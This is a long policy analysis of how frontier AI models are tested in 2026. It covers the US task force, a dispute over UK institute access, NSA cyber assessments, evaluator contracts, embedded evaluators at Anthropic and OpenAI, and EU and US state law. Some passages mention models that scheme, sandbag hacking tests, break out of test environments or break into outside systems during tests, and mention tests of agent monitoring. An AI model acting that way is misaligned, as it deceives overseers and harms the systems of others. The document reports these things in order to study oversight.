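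Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October after meeting leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, so an intelligence official again has the leading role. The task force does not include CISA, which has a part in the June order, as Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. CISA works with hospitals, utilities and other organisations that would have to defend themselves against these models, so its absence could make it harder to turn test results into practical protection.

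The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including cybersecurity. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, are to run a working group on the accord, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

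The task force has been firmer about incident reporting than about testing. It called reporting security incidents a national security obligation but specified no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Clayton may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the task force discussed standards for developers again on 12 November. If the industry body goes ahead, companies would have a large part in writing the safety standards, while the NSA would keep its own test of cyber capability.

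### The dispute over British access

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York.

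A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for the United States to test models first. One was "because they're American companies", and the official added that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That was not the practice in late 2024, when the American and British institutes tested models jointly. The other reason was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported this second reason.

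The security argument has some merit for a model that nobody else has, because every additional copy or access point adds a chance of a leak, and a delay gives American defenders time to repair flaws that the model can find. The argument is much weaker for a model already on sale, as the three launched on 22 September were, because hostile states can try it too. AISI normally receives versions without cyber safeguards, which are more dangerous than the public ones, but a close ally's testing institute is an unlikely source of attacks on American networks.

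Trump's objection was more political. He said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). On this view, the problem is foreign influence over American companies, which better security at AISI would not solve.

Anthropic appeared to comply. It did not give AISI access to its model Mythos 5.1, as AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico on the request, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Kommersant, citing Politico, reported that the companies raised no objection.

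When and why Anthropic began to hold back models is less clear. Kommersant dates the request to late September and presents the decision on Mythos 5.1 as a response to it. But on 25 September Kelly was already describing the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Either the White House had told Anthropic what it wanted before the press found out, or Anthropic had held back the first model for its own reasons. Bloomberg also reported that earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so the company had reason to be cautious about sharing models with a foreign government.

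The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, and that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) in The Straits Times. OpenAI has since let AISI test its Astra models, which fits the Telegraph's report.

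Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days without early access matches the gap between the two newspaper reports, but the interruption was longer if Anthropic was already withholding models earlier in September. The reversal gave AISI no new rights. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain but expected a fight over the British government's plans to push for tougher security measures and international regulation. If the White House objects to those plans, it could make the same request again.

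The episode also supports Ropes & Gray's prediction about voluntary rules. As reported, the White House cited no law in its request, and section 3 contains nothing about keeping models from allied governments. Still, at least one developer appears to have complied with the request. Large AI companies need the government's goodwill for many things besides testing, so an informal request can work much like an order.

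### Who should check the NSA?

Two days before the reversal, the Federation of American Scientists published Mingyan Liu's critique of section 3, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Under the order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides whether a particular model meets it. Liu argues that giving one person both roles makes the system less credible because no outsider with the right expertise can catch errors.

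If the threshold is too low, companies would have to submit many harmless models, which would use up the time of the few people qualified to test them. If it is too high, or if testers give a model too small a token budget, a dangerous model would pass as ordinary, and the developer would have no reason under the framework to give defenders a head start. If the test is classified, the NSA's staff and the officials it consults would have to notice such a mistake without the help of rival researchers, who might catch it in an unclassified test.

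Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme through which federal agencies approve cloud services.

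This would provide a real technical check but only limited independence. The centres would be free of the developers' influence, but they would still rely on the government for income. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage. Those relationships would help the centres start quickly, but might also make a centre reluctant to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so a centre under contract to the department would be checking one of its client's own agencies.

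One argument for keeping everything inside the NSA is secrecy. Attackers could learn from a detailed benchmark which skills matter and what the NSA knows. Developers could also train a model to do well on published tasks or, to avoid designation, to score just below the threshold. These are strong reasons to keep the tasks and the exact threshold classified, but they are weaker objections to Liu's proposal, because staff at the research centres can hold clearances and would not have to publish anything. They also do not justify withholding the unclassified framework, from which readers could learn how the process works without learning what is in the test.

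The better objection is that another assessor would slow testing. Liu concedes that it would add time and cost, but considers both manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and buildings. But the window is at most 30 days, and developers now release new models every few weeks. If an outside centre repeated every test, it could use up most of the window. It would cause less delay if it reviewed the benchmark and the threshold between releases, and then rechecked only results close to the threshold. This approach would catch a badly chosen standard, which affects every model, more reliably than a mistake in a single test.

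Liu's second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The order contains no such criteria, although early access to a powerful model could be valuable to a company, and Ropes & Gray warned of a tiered system in which some firms get the best models first. The proposal would restore part of the civilian agency's role. The argument for secrecy hardly applies here, since a list of qualifications for a bank or a power company reveals nothing about how to attack one.

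Neither change would need a new law. Section 3 allows officials to share assessments with researchers where appropriate, so the NSA could already invite a research centre to examine its benchmark.

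## Which independent organisations test, and what do their agreements allow?

The companies and non-profits that test frontier models have even less leverage than AISI, because a developer can turn them away without offending a government. The terms they negotiate determine what they see and how much of it they may publish. Few of them specialise in cyberattacks. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 mostly concern the danger that a model might act against its developer's wishes, rather than cyberattacks.

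### Cyber specialists and general evaluators

Irregular, called Pattern Labs until 2025, is the main private specialist in cyber tests. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named Irregular, METR and Apollo Research as the three independent groups that had tested its models.

Irregular is a business that announced $80 million from venture capital investors in September 2025, and the developers whose models it tests are also potential customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or in subsidised use of its models, and that payment never depends on the result. A tester that reports something unwelcome therefore keeps its fee, but it may not get the next contract. Testers also need OpenAI to review and approve what they publish about their assessments,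 and Irregular's report on GPT-5 went through this review.

Accenture, the consulting company, may become a much larger tester. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead a programme to evaluate models, red-team them (attack them to find weaknesses) and test their safeguards. Cyber tests would fit this description, but Anthropic did not single them out.

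METR and Apollo Research are general evaluators. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Most of its past research measured what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. An agent that can work alone on software for hours has some of the skills an attacker needs, but METR's measurements don't show whether it can break into a network. According to its publications list, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, before their release.

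METR is funded mostly by donations. It does not take money from AI companies or gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it uses many free tokens from the companies. Its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

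Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Apollo's *Scheming research* describes the organisation's work on GPT-5.6 Sol as a test of scheming, strategic deception and sabotage. Such testing matters to cyber testers because a model that hides its abilities would get a misleadingly low score on a hacking test. SecureBio, another tester that both OpenAI and Anthropic have used, specialises in biological risks.

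### What an access agreement has to settle

Early agreements gave testers few rights. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, examined GPT-4 and an early version of Claude under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and that nobody formally expected its findings to affect a release. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. METR therefore asked people not to say it had audited either model.

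*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. Black-box access only lets an auditor send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and the company's own test results. The paper argues that auditors should always state which kinds they had, because readers cannot interpret the result otherwise. Readers also need to know the other terms of the agreement to interpret the result.

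A test result applies to the version of the model that was tested. In 2024, outside testers of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had black-box access to a February version for some weeks, according to Google's technical report, as quoted in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. OpenAI gave testers of its o3 model both early versions and the final launch candidates. As with AISI's proxy models, a result from an early version may not hold for the one on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the launch version can be too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A model that is very good at hacking could be used inside the company for months before any outsider measured its abilities.

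OpenAI let its cyber and biosecurity testers try models with and without safeguards, and Google's testers could turn filters down or off in 2024. Testers need the version without safeguards to measure a model's full capability, and the version with them to assess how well the safeguards work.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show outsiders only a summary. OpenAI has given several testers direct access to the full text so they could look for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). When a model fails at an attack, testers who can't read its reasoning are less likely to find out whether it lacked the skill, held back,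 or recognised that it was in a test. Even the full text may not reveal everything that influenced the model's behaviour.

If a model succeeds at a task in a short test, it has the ability, but a low score may be only a lower bound on what it can do, as with a small token budget. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and expected that more elicitation would produce higher scores.

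Confidentiality protects both developers and testers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by a code name. Companies have reason to insist on such care. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Testers also have secrets to protect, and OpenAI will agree, where needed, not to retain data from a test. AISI wants the same guarantee from developers.

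The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 define confidential information broadly enough to include the tester's own results from unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself. A tester bound by such a clause cannot tell readers which conditions limited its work unless OpenAI permits it. The definition of an unreleased model also covers individual versions and snapshots, so results from an early version that is never released could remain secret after the finished model is in public use. Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

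A developer that reads a draft can correct mistakes and spot details that would help attackers. Under OpenAI's contracts, testers also need its written approval before they publish. The company says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit its approval to those grounds. When a developer can withhold approval, the absence of critical reports is weak evidence that its models are safe, because outsiders cannot know whether testers found nothing or the company blocked their findings.

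A right to redact is narrower, since the company can remove passages but must leave the rest. Its effect depends largely on whether testers may say that something is missing. METR negotiated the right to disclose this with Anthropic. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it could compare the public text with the original, and it assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. Without such an assessment, readers cannot tell a weak argument from a strong one whose evidence the company has removed.

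Delaying publication is easier to justify in cyber testing than in most fields, because a report on a weakness in a model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer fixed it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the seven principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September 2026 include time to fix findings before publication. But an agreement that allows delay needs a deadline. Without one, a company could postpone a report until the model is obsolete, and outsiders could no longer rely on the tester to warn them in time.

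A report should state who paid for the test, whether the fee depended on the result, and whether the tester has other business with the developer. Payment does not change what a tester can observe, but without these details readers cannot tell how much incentive the tester had to be lenient.

The last term is legal protection. Testing for misuse often involves breaking a company's terms of service, for example by asking a model for working attack code. The excerpts from OpenAI's contracts set out testers' obligations to the company but include no promise not to sue testers who act in good faith. Testers who fear a lawsuit may avoid the most aggressive tests, which would make a report of no problems less reassuring.

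### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to a closer arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside it with access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. The company compared the evaluators to bank examiners who work full-time inside large banks. It argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, and that evaluators could examine the evidence on the public's behalf.

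Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's risk assessment team (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have narrower rights to publish.

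The first large report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerned the speed of Anthropic's research, not cyberattacks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks and conducted around fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic exercised its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR used its right to say so, and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

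A UK House of Commons committee then asked for the missing parts. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused because they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers progress faster. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Employee-like access reduced the gap between what METR and Anthropic knew, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement.

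OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, promising "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme that followed appeared much more restrictive than that. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internal workings.

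The table below compares these agreements with Anthropic's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of OpenAI's terms. Others come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. "Alignment" means that a model behaves as its developer intends.

| Agreement | Subject | Models and information | People and time | Publication |
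|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risk assessments, including one of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Internal tools and systems, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Six people; the research assessment took eleven weeks | METR publishes; Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto, and METR can disclose that it made them |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Selected released and unreleased models, versions from during training, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
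| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then probably its monitoring | Model versions from that run, transcripts of training and tests, and monitoring records | Two assessments planned | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, at least one of them internal; selected tests and transcripts | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal models stay private |
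| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring of training, debugging and alignment | The internal workings of models, which Goodfire analyses with its own software | Continuing work alongside OpenAI's researchers | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction, since access to such models is a main reason to put evaluators inside a company. If Transluce found a serious problem in a model that OpenAI used only internally, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

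Some terms partly make up for the limits on what Transluce can publish. It can disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Its complete report, including findings the public will not see, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some authority over the company. Transluce can also appeal to the committee in a dispute. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. The published list of terms mentions neither access to models without safeguards nor protection from legal action.

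Under an unusual rule, Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing an employee's misunderstanding as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it, such as an employee's account that managers ignored a warning.

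None of these agreements, as the parties have described them, provides for a test of offensive cyber capability. At Anthropic, METR has examined automated research and misaligned behaviour. The first assessments at OpenAI concentrate on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. This work could still produce findings relevant to cybersecurity. For example, METR's search through a training run could find attempts to break out of a test environment, and its work on monitoring could show whether OpenAI would notice an attack by its own model. But these assessments will not show whether a model can move through a company's network and steal its data. For that information, the public still depends on government institutes, firms such as Irregular and the developers themselves.

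### Can an invited tester be independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. Gyges wrote in September, soon after Amodei had named METR as a possible embedded evaluator. The evidence of closeness is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

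These objections still apply to METR even though it refuses company money, because its work also depends on access. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR again, and METR could not then do the assessments its donors fund. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may soften its wording without being told to. The comparison with bank examiners is also weak here, since a bank can't dismiss an examiner the government has sent.

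METR's record suggests that it can still reach unwelcome conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR staff also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. These are real criticisms, but a company can accept them fairly easily. Concluding that a company should stop using a valuable model would be a harder test of METR's independence.

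Accenture, by contrast, is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's goodwill, but Anthropic will pay for its evaluations. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it examines or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may not fully meet these criteria, because it uses Claude heavily in its own business and sells AI services to clients.

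When Anthropic announced the partnership, it wrote that funding should come from pooled or government sources, but that it would pay directly because neither yet existed. In a pooled system, all developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose the testers. No tester would then depend on one company's fees, and developers could not choose a lenient one. The rules would need to prevent the largest contributors from controlling the fund and make the levy hard to withdraw after a bad report.

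Testers can also avoid company money by relying on donations, but probably not on the scale Anthropic has in mind. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $400 million a year between them. METR's $71 million in commitments was large for a non-profit, and METR wants to use it for several kinds of research besides company assessments. Cyber specialists also have well-paid alternatives in private security work. A pooled fund could pay enough to attract them, but it would not by itself make a developer open its systems to the testers the fund chose.

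Accreditation would address testers' competence as well as their conflicts of interest. In one version, the British proposal by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, a national body would certify testing firms. Testers have also begun to set their own standards. Transluce will describe the conditions of its OpenAI pilot according to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. An accreditation body could check that evaluators have the expertise and that their tests are repeatable. It could also require firms to disclose their clients and make evaluators wait before taking jobs at companies they have assessed.

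The obstacle to accrediting testers is that the science is immature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verification and auditing is premature, because companies do not yet make claims about loss of control that are precise enough to verify. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. This objection is weaker for cyber capability, because a tester can at least check whether an exploit works or an agent reached the database. An accreditor could ask cyber testers to report their token budgets, number of attempts and use of safeguards without waiting for a settled theory of AI risk. It would be much harder to certify someone to judge whether a model is safe overall.

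Cotra would rather have evaluators publish as much evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then also judge the evaluators, and companies would find it harder to use friendly evaluators to avoid scrutiny. This is probably the best protection against hidden bias, since it works even when nobody can prove a conflict of interest. But it depends on the right to publish, and Anthropic's redactions show how easily a company can limit that right. The public also has an interest in withholding some evidence from cyber tests, because attackers could use a full transcript of a successful attack as instructions.

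All these remedies assume that the developer has invited the tester. A legal safe harbour would help researchers without an invitation. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. It also asked for a technical safe harbour, under which companies would not suspend these researchers' accounts. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) combined the safe harbour idea with standard forms for reporting flaws and broader programmes for receiving the reports, modelled on established practice in software security.

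The technical promise is harder to keep for cyber research than for most other subjects. A researcher who tests whether a model will help with an attack sends it the same requests as a criminal would, and an automatic filter cannot reliably tell the two apart. One solution in the 2024 proposal is for universities or other trusted bodies to vet researchers, so that the company does not choose its own critics. Vetting takes time and favours people at well-known institutions, but without it a company would have to tolerate attackers who claimed to be doing research.

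A safe harbour would let researchers produce evidence that a developer could not block by refusing approval, and it would cost little compared with embedded evaluation. Its protection would be limited, because a company can give up its own legal claims but cannot bind prosecutors or permit attacks on other people's systems. Uninvited researchers also normally test only the public version of a model, with its safeguards on and much of its reasoning hidden. They can show that the safeguards fail, but they can seldom measure everything the model could do without them. To test an unreleased model, they would still need the developer's consent or a law that compelled access.

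## When does the law require outside testing or reporting?

Most tests of frontier models happen because a developer agreed to them. A law could require a developer to do four separate things: test a model, let outsiders test it, publish a summary of the results, and report incidents. A company could do some of these without the others, for example by testing a model thoroughly with its own staff and publishing the results without giving outsiders access.

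The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests, but it relies on a voluntary code with two exceptions. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely followed the other two states' definitions and thresholds. In the table, a large developer is one with yearly revenue above $500 million.

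| Source of the duty | On whom, and from when | Testing | Outside testing | Publication | Incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Required | Expected of companies that sign the Code, with two exceptions | Summaries under the Code, where needed to manage risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of yearly sales |
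| California, SB 53 | Large developers, since 1 January 2026 | Risk assessments under the company's own framework | Not required | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | Not required | As in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
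| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers, from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | As in California | No test of the model, but a yearly independent audit | As in California, plus a summary of the audit | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US task force statement | All AI companies, since 9 October 2026 | None | None | None in general | "Immediately" | None named |

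### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are models at or near the frontier, whose failure or misuse could do damage across the EU. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models, but warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the threshold.

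Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. It does not require them to use outside testers. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary, but that regulators presume a company complies with the Act if it follows the Code. A company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

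The Code requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators assess its model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions. A company may skip outside evaluation if its model is demonstrably as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exception should rarely apply when a new model is much better at hacking than its predecessors. The second is a larger gap for cyber tests, because there are few specialists and a developer that offers poor terms may struggle to find any. A company that uses either exception must justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

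The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists "cyber offence" among the four risks every signatory must assess. It defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. It also includes some terms that testers have struggled to negotiate. After a model goes on sale, the developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, to the model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not train on their tests without permission, or take legal or technical action against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules. Except in unusual cases, those rules may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

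These terms are considerably better than those in the contract excerpts OpenAI published, but they apply to monitoring after release, when a dangerous model would already be in use. For tests before release, the Code calls for adequate access and leaves much of the detail to the company and the evaluator.

Companies send most of the resulting information to the AI Office and publish much less of it. By the day a model goes on the market, the company must give the office a report with all relevant test results, at least five random samples from each test, and any outside evaluators' reports that confidentiality allows. The full report can come up to 15 business days later if the office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company submits an interim version without delay. Companies publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

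The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

### What the Commission can do itself

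Before August 2026, European officials depended on developers to cooperate voluntarily, as AISI still does. Anthropic, for example, had offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said developers would have to comply with requests for information and for access to models from August.

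The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the company's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. The office must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission cannot use this power as a routine check before every release.

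The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also set a deadline and make the company switch off any logging that would record the tests. AISI can only ask developers for this access and these conditions.

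The Commission may also appoint outside experts to test on its behalf. It must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, which could complicate appointing a firm such as Irregular that works for several developers. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs preliminary evidence that the company has broken the Act to do this, so a high score on a hacking test would not be enough by itself.

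Staffing may limit these powers more than the law does. According to the title of Pisonero Hernández's article, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The people who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the office's safety unit alone. Their model for recruitment was AISI, which pays technical staff well above normal government rates.

### Does the research exemption cover internal tests?

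The Commission first used its powers after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

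Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, which it must do before it can impose a fine. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open them against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or possibly January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

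The main legal obstacle is the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that the incidents happened during testing. If an unreleased model falls outside this definition, the duty to assess its risks and the Commission's power to demand access to it may not yet apply.

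People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code gives this view some support, because signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development. But the Code is a voluntary way of complying with the Act, so it probably cannot extend the Act to models that the definition leaves out.

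The exemption covers models only before they are on the market. A company that tested a model it was already selling could not easily rely on the exemption, so the outcome may depend on which model was involved in each incident. If the companies win on unreleased models, EU law would be weakest during pre-release testing, when a model's abilities are least understood.

### The three state laws

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 rely mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, and must follow it. In that sense the laws require testing, but the company chooses the tests, the token budgets and the threshold for concern.

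The laws also require developers to disclose outside testing, but don't require them to have any done. Under the Illinois law, a company must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. The disclosure still has some value because customers and journalists can see which companies use outside evaluators.

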